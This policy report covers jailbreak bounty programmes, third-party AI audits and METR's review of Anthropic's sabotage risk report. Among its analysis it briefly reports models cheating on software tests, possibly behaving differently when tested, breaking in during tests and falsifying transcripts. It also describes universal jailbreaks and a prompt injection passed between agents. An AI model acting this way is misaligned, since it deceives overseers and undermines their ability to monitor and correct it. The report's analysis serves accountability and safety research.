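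*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four later systems. Hunters now had eight questions, and an attack was "high-risk" if it passed on more than five. The last column below counts attacks that passed on all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Attacks that passed on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
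| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap first filter and a stronger second one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| The production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The first system had the same basic design as the prototype but refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic. Bounty hunters broke it completely four times, so much of the prototype's strength probably came from blocking nearly everything suspicious.

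The production version refused 0.05% of traffic, and hunters found one high-risk attack in 1,736 hours. This is encouraging, but the counts of successful attacks are small. If the production version were as easy to break as the first system, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and hunters would find one or none about 12% of the time.

### What a null result proves

If hunters find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of *r* per hour, the chance that they find none in 3,000 hours is e^(−3,000*r*), which equals 5% when *r* is about 0.001. A 3,000-hour search that finds nothing therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about one find per 1,000 hours. The bound would be about one per 1,600 hours for a search of 4,720 hours, and about one per 580 hours for the 1,736 hours spent on the production version.

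These bounds rule out easy attacks. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, a person of similar skill has about a 0.3% chance of finding one in three hours. But 50 such people working 40 hours each would have an 86% chance (1 − e⁻²) of finding at least one between them.

The calculation also treats every hour as equal, which is unrealistic because 3,000 hours split among a thousand people are a much weaker test than the same hours split among thirty. The 183 active hunters averaged about 26 hours each. In the later rounds, the four complete breaks of the first system took 27 hours on average, and the one complete break of the second took 100. Many hunters in the original bounty may have stopped before they had much chance of finding anything.

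The bound applies only to searchers with the same skill, as the third system in the table shows. Nobody in the bounty found an attack that passed on all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's toolkit in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but five days after those results came out, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten it to help with cyberattacks.

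Bounty hunters also have different incentives from people who want a weapon. At one find per 1,000 hours, someone working for a $15,000 prize would earn $15 an hour on average, plus any smaller awards for partial success. The original bounty paid its hunters roughly $20 an hour overall, which is too little to keep many skilled security researchers working for weeks. Hunters earned nothing extra for getting answers with more than half the detail of the unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks.

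### The current programmes

By May 2026, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* was permanent and offered up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak related to biological threats. Accepted applicants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its current filters, so their results apply to what customers use. Anthropic also uses the programme to check whether its monitoring detects the attacks. It decides what qualifies at its "sole criteria and discretion", using an internal rubric.

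OpenAI runs a similar bounty for biology but has changed the test several times. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that would get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten questions. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced this to five questions and covered the model only in the desktop version of the coding tool Codex. The prompt had to work from a clean chat without triggering moderation, and only the first person to succeed would get the full $25,000. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000.

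A finding therefore means different things at the two companies. An attack that needs a different prompt for each question could still help a criminal, but it would fail OpenAI's test, although the company could choose to give a smaller award for it. The July announcement doesn't include results from the earlier rounds, so outsiders can't compare them with Anthropic's.

Anthropic's second programme is a HackerOne channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks. In mid-2026 the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, over an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks. Anthropic opened the channel when the model returned.

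| Programme | Who may take part | Top reward | What participants may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | No jailbreak without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber | Anyone | None | Their findings, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | No prompts, outputs or findings |

Most other developers offer less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Someone who finds a jailbreak in a Google model can click a "thumbs-down" button under the answer or fill in a legal complaint form. Neither has room to explain how the jailbreak works, and Google doesn't promise to act on either. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal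 jailbreak to that address, with evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

The two writers suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence, since a record that the company knew of a danger could help someone prove negligence. Google's explanation is that bounties are the wrong tool for the problem. Even if Google is right, a company can accept a report and confirm receipt without paying for it or promising a quick fix.

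### Safe harbour

Anyone who tries to get weapons instructions out of a chatbot is probably breaking its terms of service, whatever their reasons. The company could close their account or, in principle, sue. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer seek charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, points out in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. A person who studies how a chatbot responds to dangerous requests may not be looking for a security flaw.

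The policy also doesn't protect researchers from account bans. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws. They propose extending to AI safety the kind of protection that security researchers already have. A useful safe harbour would need to cover both legal action and account bans, because a promise not to sue is little help to a researcher who can no longer log in. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

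In 2025, Longpre and other co-authors proposed a common form for reporting flaws and a shared system for routing reports to everyone affected. The form matters because models' outputs vary. A developer that receives only a screenshot can't tell how often the attack works or whether it still works on the current version. A report that gives the version, the settings, the prompts and the number of successes in, say, 20 tries would answer those questions, and a second developer could run the same test on its own model.

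Some of these proposals are now in use:

- HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else does. It is voluntary, and it is unclear which frontier developers, if any, have signed up.
- In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. This centre has coordinated software repairs among affected companies since 1988. FLARE-AI is at an early stage, and developers can ignore what it sends them.
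- Anthropic's cyber channel lets a finder report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. The biology bounties have no clear permission for this.

The routing of reports has therefore advanced further than the protection of the people who write them.

### Who chooses the hunters

Developers have good reasons to vet people before a biology bounty. Participants get a list of dangerous questions and permission to spend weeks trying to get the model to answer them. If anyone could join, a would-be attacker could claim to be a bounty hunter, and the company's monitors would have trouble distinguishing them from genuine participants. The questions also need to be confidential because a leaked list would help attackers and would help developers train filters to pass that specific test.

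Critics reply that vetting lets a company choose its own testers. The company also writes the rubric, grades the reports and decides what to make public. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to score successful attacks low. Even well-connected testers have limited influence. FAR.AI has direct contacts at many developers, but Gleave finds that the developers dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetables for fixes.

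Non-disclosure agreements also put some people off. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, perhaps without pay. Users of the forum Hacker News made similar complaints about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty. Someone who doesn't join the programme can post a jailbreak on social media or sell it, and Anthropic has warned about such sales.

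The evidence on vetting is mixed. Anthropic accepted about half of the applicants to its 2024 bounty, including newcomers, so it did not hand-pick a few friendly experts. Participants in the later public challenge found a universal jailbreak, while the vetted group had found none, but the systems were probably different, so it would be unfair to blame vetting for the difference in results.

Permanent secrecy is much harder to defend. CyberScoop reports that under its policy for ordinary software flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. Its biology bounty forbids participants from disclosing even jailbreaks the company has fixed. Biology does call for more caution, because the answers a jailbreak produces stay dangerous after the fix. But a participant could say, without revealing a prompt or an answer, that a universal jailbreak existed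 in March and that the company took six weeks to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar arrangement, in which the confidentiality agreement would cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. It would also make exceptions for reports to governments and to other affected developers.

### What a common standard would contain

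A standard for AI bounties could adapt the four parts of a software bounty. The scope would name the model version and cover the whole product, including the software around the filters. The definition of a universal jailbreak would specify the number of questions, how detailed the answers must be, and whether a single prompt must work for all the questions. The questions would stay secret, but an independent expert would check that they match what an attacker would need to know.

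A bounty program would need a public rubric for grading severity and a way to appeal grades to someone outside the company. Payment would depend on the grade, so that hunters could estimate their reward beforehand. The company could have a fixed time to confirm a report and another to repair the flaw or explain the delay. After a third fixed period, the finder could publish a general account of the flaw. The rules would include a safe harbour against lawsuits and account bans.

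The standard should also specify how to report a search that finds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues come close to a good model. They report attempts, finds, discovery times and the share of ordinary traffic each system refused. The refusal rate is essential because any company can get a null result by blocking nearly everything. They could also have reported how the hours were divided among the hunters.

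No organisation appears to be drafting all of this. HackerOne has written legal terms, and the FLARE-AI researchers are working on how to route reports. Anthropic and its partners have gone furthest on common grades by drafting a severity scale. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to grade software flaws. The draft scale covers only cyberattacks, although the largest jailbreak bounties are for biology.

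Using the scale to set bounty rewards would also need care. Anthropic gives a jailbreak zero on discoverability, one of the four scores, if it took months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That makes sense for estimating the immediate danger, but if rewards followed the same grade, hunters would earn less for difficult finds and for keeping them confidential, when a bounty should encourage both. Payment should depend on what the jailbreak makes possible, and secrecy should affect only how urgently the company has to respond.

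Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose eventually giving most of the work to an independent clearinghouse. It would vet the hunters, grade their reports, alert every affected developer and the government at the same time, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the repairs took. Participating developers would fund the rewards. This would address the complaint that companies choose their own examiners, and hunters would still be vetted. But the clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many models at once, so it would need very good security. It would also depend on developers agreeing to take part, and three of the five developers Barton-Cooper and Gleave examined don't yet accept jailbreaks in their own disclosure programmes.

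## Third-party assessment and the proposed assurance levels

With the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, developers would no longer grade jailbreaks themselves. But customers also worry about other risks, such as a model deceiving its users or being stolen. For evidence on most of these risks, they depend on outside assessors invited by the developer.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveys third-party assessments as of December 2025 and proposes four assurance levels for grading how much confidence they deserve. The paper came out with the launch of AVERI, a non-profit institute founded by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief. Fortune (2026) reported the launch in January. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute does not intend to become an auditor, though it plans some pilot audits. Several of his co-authors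 work for organisations that could carry out audits and would gain work if the proposal were adopted, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions.

### The market

A few specialised organisations, many of them non-profits, do most of the safety testing that goes beyond what an ordinary user could do. METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete and reviews developers' own risk reports. Apollo Research looks for deception, SecureBio assesses biological risks, Transluce studies models' internals, and Irregular runs hacking tests. Brundage and colleagues put METR at 21–50 staff, Apollo at 15–20, and the whole field, including government institutes, at a few hundred full-time employees.

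In December 2025 most assessors had the same access as the public. A few could test a model before release, but they rarely started more than a few weeks ahead, and some had only days. Developers sometimes updated the model during a test, limited the number of queries, or switched to a weaker copy when their computers were busy. They often declined to promise not to train on the assessor's questions.

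Philanthropists and developers provide most of the money for third-party assessment. Each assessor negotiates a confidential contract with the developer, which has considerable influence over the scope, the timing and what the assessor may publish. Some developers don't name their assessors. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside testing without saying who did it, so readers can't ask the testers what they found.

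Large certification firms have far more staff, but their audits check a company's procedures and don't establish whether its model is dangerous. Several leading developers commission audits to established standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which examine how a company protects information. The same limit applies to ISO/IEC 42001 certification and to Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, which adapts this approach to AI. One step in the guidelines is to verify that the company has a corrective plan for each audit finding and applies the fix at the right level, for instance by retraining the model.

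Coverage is also uneven between developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have regular outside assessors and in 2025 tested each other's models, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of a Chinese model before its release.

### METR's review of a sabotage report

The most detailed public record of an outside review comes from METR's work with Anthropic. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models posed a very low risk of acting on their own in ways that lead to catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) alongside it. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach the lowest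 of their four assurance levels.

Anthropic wrote another such report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It covers eight ways the model could commit sabotage, such as hiding weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of later models or distorting decisions inside a government. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists the non-public evidence that Anthropic shared: the unredacted report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's work took three weeks, from 11 February to 4 March.

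Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version, mostly to protect intellectual property. METR read all five and agreed that publishing them would harm Anthropic somewhat and that the public would learn little about the risk from them, although Anthropic could safely have published part of one. This check is valuable by itself because readers of a redacted report otherwise can't tell whether the missing passages contain bad news.

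METR graded 15 of Anthropic's claims and agreed or mostly agreed with 14, including the overall conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it found significant weaknesses in the reasoning behind eight. The report's case depends heavily on four general claims.

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous, coherent goals of its own | Significant issues | Mostly |
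| Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Opus 4.6 has too little ability to reason and plan in secret to do ambitious harm easily | Significant issues | Yes |

METR's doubt about the third claim weakens the second. A search that finds no dangerous goals is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden them. METR suspected that Opus 4.6 might recognise artificial test scenarios and behave differently in them. METR also knew of mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In its own software tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it didn't check the two models in the same way.

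METR was also unconvinced by the evidence on the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three had said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR pointed out that the follow-up might have pressured them, and recommended tests that could rule out dangerous abilities.

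METR had to take Anthropic's word for much of the rest. Anthropic told METR that one set of experiments, on whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological problems that probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR became less worried about the result but expected more undiscovered errors elsewhere in the report. Anthropic also disclosed that an automated scan for training tasks that rewarded seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Staff had checked those briefly and found nothing worse than in the others. An auditor with deeper access could have rerun the experiments and read the unscanned tasks.

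Anthropic did not discover the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 until August, so it could not have told outside reviewers about it before then. In March, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The statement about public use was accurate, since the break-in happened in a test. Knowing about the break-in might not have changed METR's conclusion, but it was relevant evidence about how the model behaves when a task goes wrong. One of METR's recommendations addressed a similar gap in Anthropic's knowledge. Anthropic was monitoring about 10% of its staff's use of the coding tool Claude Code, and METR wanted this closer to 100%.

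Anthropic could also veto publication of the review. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the model was trained, and Anthropic allowed the rest. But the threat of a veto can soften a report even if the developer never uses it. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly from the start that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let the developer remove sensitive details but not block publication.

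After seeing METR's draft review, Anthropic revised its report, and METR wrote a second review that dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommends the earlier one. Other assessors should also publish both versions so that readers can see what the developer changed in response to criticism.

METR completed at least two more assessments in 2026. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument about the risk of its models automating AI research, again in two versions. It also ran an exercise covering several developers. According to URIBurner's summary of the results, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found no long-term power-seeking goals at any of them but acknowledged predictable gaps in the companies' monitoring. This is a lot of work for an organisation of a few dozen people, and it leaves the public record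 heavily dependent on one assessor.

### How a correct finding can mislead

METR's Opus 4.6 review was mostly about one model. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should eventually assess the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can give a false impression of the rest. They call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it.

Portfolio blindness means judging a company by its most visible system. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of its models in use and one is dangerous. An auditor who examines five at random has a 25% chance of examining the dangerous one, and probably less if the company chooses the five. One of the models that attacked real targets during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests was an internal research model, so a review of the company's public products would not have covered it.

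Configuration drift happens when settings change after an audit. In Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 4.8, safeguards cut successful hijackings about sixtyfold, so an accurate audit result could become badly wrong if an engineer later loosened a filter.

Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a company might have one agent that reads its email but can't send anything, and another that sends files but never reads messages from strangers. Each might pass its own test. But if the company connects them, a stranger's email could contain instructions that the first agent passes to the second, which then sends the stranger confidential files. Conversely, strong controls can make a model with worrying abilities acceptable to use.

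The fourth error is a mismatch of security boundaries. A developer may protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters the auditor had tested. Theft is a realistic worry because at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues.

To avoid all four errors, auditors need access to internal models, computing records, security systems and staff, and few developers have granted it. The assurance levels are meant to show which errors an audit could have missed.

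### The four levels

Brundage and colleagues call them AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Black-box access to several versions of a system, plus its reasoning and word probabilities; filters on or off; some internal documents | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; records of decisions and computing use; staff in several departments | White-box access to all models; training data; internal safety communications; any system or decision | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice visits to sites |
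| Methods | Private tests, some red-teaming, document review, a few interviews | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; checking that the audited model is the one customers get | Automated monitoring; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
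| Cannot detect | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Completely new ways of evading checks |
| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Ready, as forecast in January 2026 | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

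They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-4 is for situations as demanding as an arms-control treaty, such as checking that the United States and China are both complying with an AI safety agreement.

Based on loose cost estimates, the lowest level may not always be the cheapest. An AAL-1 audit covers one system and goes out of date quickly. A developer that released a model every two months and bought an AAL-1 audit for each would spend $1.8–3.6 million a year, which may be close to the price of continuous oversight.

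The levels describe how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, though a buyer could easily mistake them for safety grades. An AAL-3 audit could find, with high confidence, that a company's safeguards are terrible. Auditors also need criteria for judging a company, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet produced a widely accepted set with enough detail. Two AAL-2 audits that use different criteria could reach opposite verdicts on the same company.

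A single assurance level also describes some assessments poorly. The investigators of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face worked inside the company with its internal transcripts, which resembles AAL-2 access, but they had only six days and studied one incident. Auditors should state the duration, access and methods of an assessment separately and treat the level as shorthand.

### The timetable so far

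METR's reviews show that the forecast for AAL-1 was right. No published audit had clearly reached AAL-2 by early December 2026, several months after the forecast date. METR's review of Opus 4.6 doesn't qualify, because it lasted three weeks and relied mostly on what Anthropic said. The methods may have been ready earlier, but a company also has to let an auditor use them.

The closest candidate for an AAL-2 audit is a pilot that began on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The four organisations are to evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. The terms cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The pilot could develop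 into an AAL-2 audit, but such an audit takes months, and the pilot was less than three weeks old in early December.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recalls that on 12 September, after a similar pledge by Anthropic, Sam Altman promised to embed evaluators with the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI's pilot doesn't keep that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from many safety researchers.

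An employee can come across a problem by accident, in a meeting or an internal message, while an assessor with a fixed scope mostly sees answers to questions agreed beforehand. AAL-3 would require access at least as broad as an employee's and the authority to follow up any concern. The most ambitious pilot at OpenAI does not meet that standard, so an AAL-3 audit in early 2027 looks very unlikely.

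### Standard contracts and insurance

With a standard contract, assessors wouldn't have to negotiate basic terms for each assessment. In December 2025, METR, Transluce, RAND, AVERI and four other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which published a first set of terms called AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 requires that the assessor's pay not depend on the findings and that the assessor disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. The assessor also chooses the methods and decides what counts as success or failure, so it isn't limited to confirming the developer's own tests.

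Standard terms could also prevent developers from shopping around for a favourable result. Suppose each of three assessors independently has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. A developer that hired all three in secret and published only the best report would have about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting a clean report. A rule that every assessment must be announced before it starts would stop this. AEF-1 is voluntary, but there are so few qualified assessors that developers would find it hard to avoid the terms if every assessor insisted on them.

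Insurers could also create demand for audits by offering better terms to businesses that choose audited models. Brundage and colleagues cite the work of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company as an example. The company has written a standard, AIUC-1, for the AI agents that businesses use, and connects certification to insurance.

Suppose a business has a 2% chance each year of losing $500,000 because of its AI customer-service agent, an expected annual loss of $10,000. An audit that gave the insurer good reason to halve that estimate would be worth about $5,000 a year to that customer. If 60 such customers used the same underlying model, a $300,000 audit of it would pay for itself within a year. Insurers are attractive sponsors of audits because they lose money when an audit is wrong.

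This works best for common, moderate losses like mistaken refunds. Insurers have no past claims to help them price the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic, and the damage would far exceed what any of them could pay. Some already exclude all harm from AI. AIUC-1 may therefore become useful to companies that buy agents while providing little information about the dangers that worry METR.

### Letting assessors in without leaking secrets

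Developers have good reasons to limit access, since leaked model weights could give away years of work. Assessors also need to keep their questions secret.

Other industries have simple ways to limit the risks of sharing confidential information. Companies discussing a merger, for example, may let a small "clean team" read confidential files in an isolated environment and keep its members out of related business decisions. An AI developer could do the same with assessors, or give them monitored laptops.

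A secure enclave offers stronger protection, because it is an area of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer encrypts the model and the assessor encrypts the questions. The chip produces a signed statement of which program it is running, and both sides check this statement before releasing their keys. The program then runs the test inside the enclave and reports only what both sides agreed to, such as a score.

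The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using its PySyft software on Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials had covered only small systems that no customer used. NIST lists a research and development agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, signed in spring 2026, which gives the US government a formal way to work on the technique.

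An enclave can prove which program tested which model, but the assessor still has to confirm that customers get the same model. One way is to send the same prompts to the public service and the tested copy, then compare the statistical patterns of their answers. A fixed program also can't follow up on a surprising result, and an enclave can't show whether managers ignore their safety staff. Enclaves would therefore be most useful for repeating an agreed benchmark, while interviews and open-ended red-teaming would still require people to trust each other with confidential information.

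### Who pays the auditor

In most assessments, the developer controls the assessor's funding or access, and often both. Financial auditing shows how this can go wrong. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen risked losing both fees if it upset Enron, and was also auditing arrangements it had helped to design. An AI assessor could face the same conflict if it helped a developer design safeguards and then certified that they work.

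Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold turned out not to exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. Brundage and colleagues blame dependence on large clients for both scandals, but Wirecard also shows that an audit is of little use if the auditor doesn't test the client's evidence. AAL-1 audits are highly vulnerable to this problem because the auditors mostly accept the company's statements without checking them.

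Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. Frontier AI has too few large companies for that rule to work easily. An auditor that earned equal fees from all six companies in the White House accord, and nothing elsewhere, would get 16.7% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest raising the limit or having auditors take on more clients outside frontier AI.

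Insurers, large business customers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry-wide levy could pay for assessments instead of the developer. The paper recommends none of these yet because there is little evidence on which works best, but it calls for progress on this by the end of 2026. A levy seems the most practical option for rare catastrophic risks, which insurers can't price and individual customers have little reason to investigate.

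An assessor funded by someone other than the developer would still depend on the developer for access. Even a charity that takes no fees needs permission to test the next model, and may soften its criticism to get it. A contract covering several future models would help, provided the developer couldn't cancel it because of an unfavourable report.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

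Assessors also depend on employees who will speak to them openly. On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was METR's technical contact there, and Wang was a programme manager.

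OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for mishandling sensitive information. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) quotes the company's statement that a "thorough investigation" found violations of clear policies. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it hasn't made the details public. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the break-in, and *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports the company's position that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

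The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, and replies that "talking to METR was my job". Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that it had given her this access for recruiting and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. The three wrote in a joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three also deny leaking concerns about monitoring the Astra model to the news site *The Information*.

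Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and parts of both could be true. An employee could break a reasonable confidentiality rule while trying to help an assessor. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI's remaining staff now know that one of METR's main contacts lost his job and says it was over how he talked to METR. Some will probably be more cautious with the next assessor.

This kind of caution has also been a concern in aviation. The US aviation regulator let some Boeing employees certify parts of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39% of such employees reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety problems. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

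The three researchers warned in their letter that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI still works with METR, which is one of the four embedded assessors. Whether auditors have lost access is harder to judge, because the November pilot gives assessors less access than Altman promised but probably more than most outsiders had before.

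A contract could make such disputes less likely by specifying which employees may speak to the assessor, what they may share and whom they can ask when unsure. It could also require the company, if it later disciplined one of them over those conversations, to give written reasons to the employee and to an independent reviewer who could see the confidential evidence.

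## The Illinois audit law and who may audit

OpenAI chose its embedded assessors and negotiated the terms of their access. From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report. The state Senate passed the bill, SB 315, by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), California and New York law have no equivalent audit requirement.

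### What the Act covers

The audit duty applies to any company that has trained or started to train a frontier model and had more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates', in the previous calendar year. The Act defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations in the original run and 2 × 10²⁵ in fine-tuning therefore qualifies. The definition excludes a model with the same abilities that took only 8 × 10²⁵ operations in total, however dangerous it is. As training becomes more efficient, the definition will exclude a growing number of capable models.

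The Act covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

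From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces these risks. It must cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of its internal-use assessments, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor checks compliance with all these duties.

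Developers have a separate duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which the audit clause does not cover. The duty is narrow because most of the definition of an incident requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents might have met that test because they falsified parts of their transcripts. Claude's four break-ins probably would not have qualified as incidents, because nobody was hurt and the models do not seem to have deceived Anthropic.

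Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first fine is 0.2% of that revenue and could cost less than a thorough audit. The Act gives the state no power to stop a release because of a bad audit report, so the law's effect will depend heavily on whether customers, journalists and investors read the reports.

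### One developer's first audit year

A hypothetical developer, Prairie, has $2 billion in revenue and one model above the threshold. In January 2027 it files a statement with the state's emergency management agency, which administers the Act, naming its main owners and contacts. It also pays a share of the agency's costs. A year later it publishes its framework and looks for an auditor. The duties to publish a framework and to be audited start on the same day, so an audit in early 2028 would have almost nothing to examine. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so Prairie asks for a report in December.

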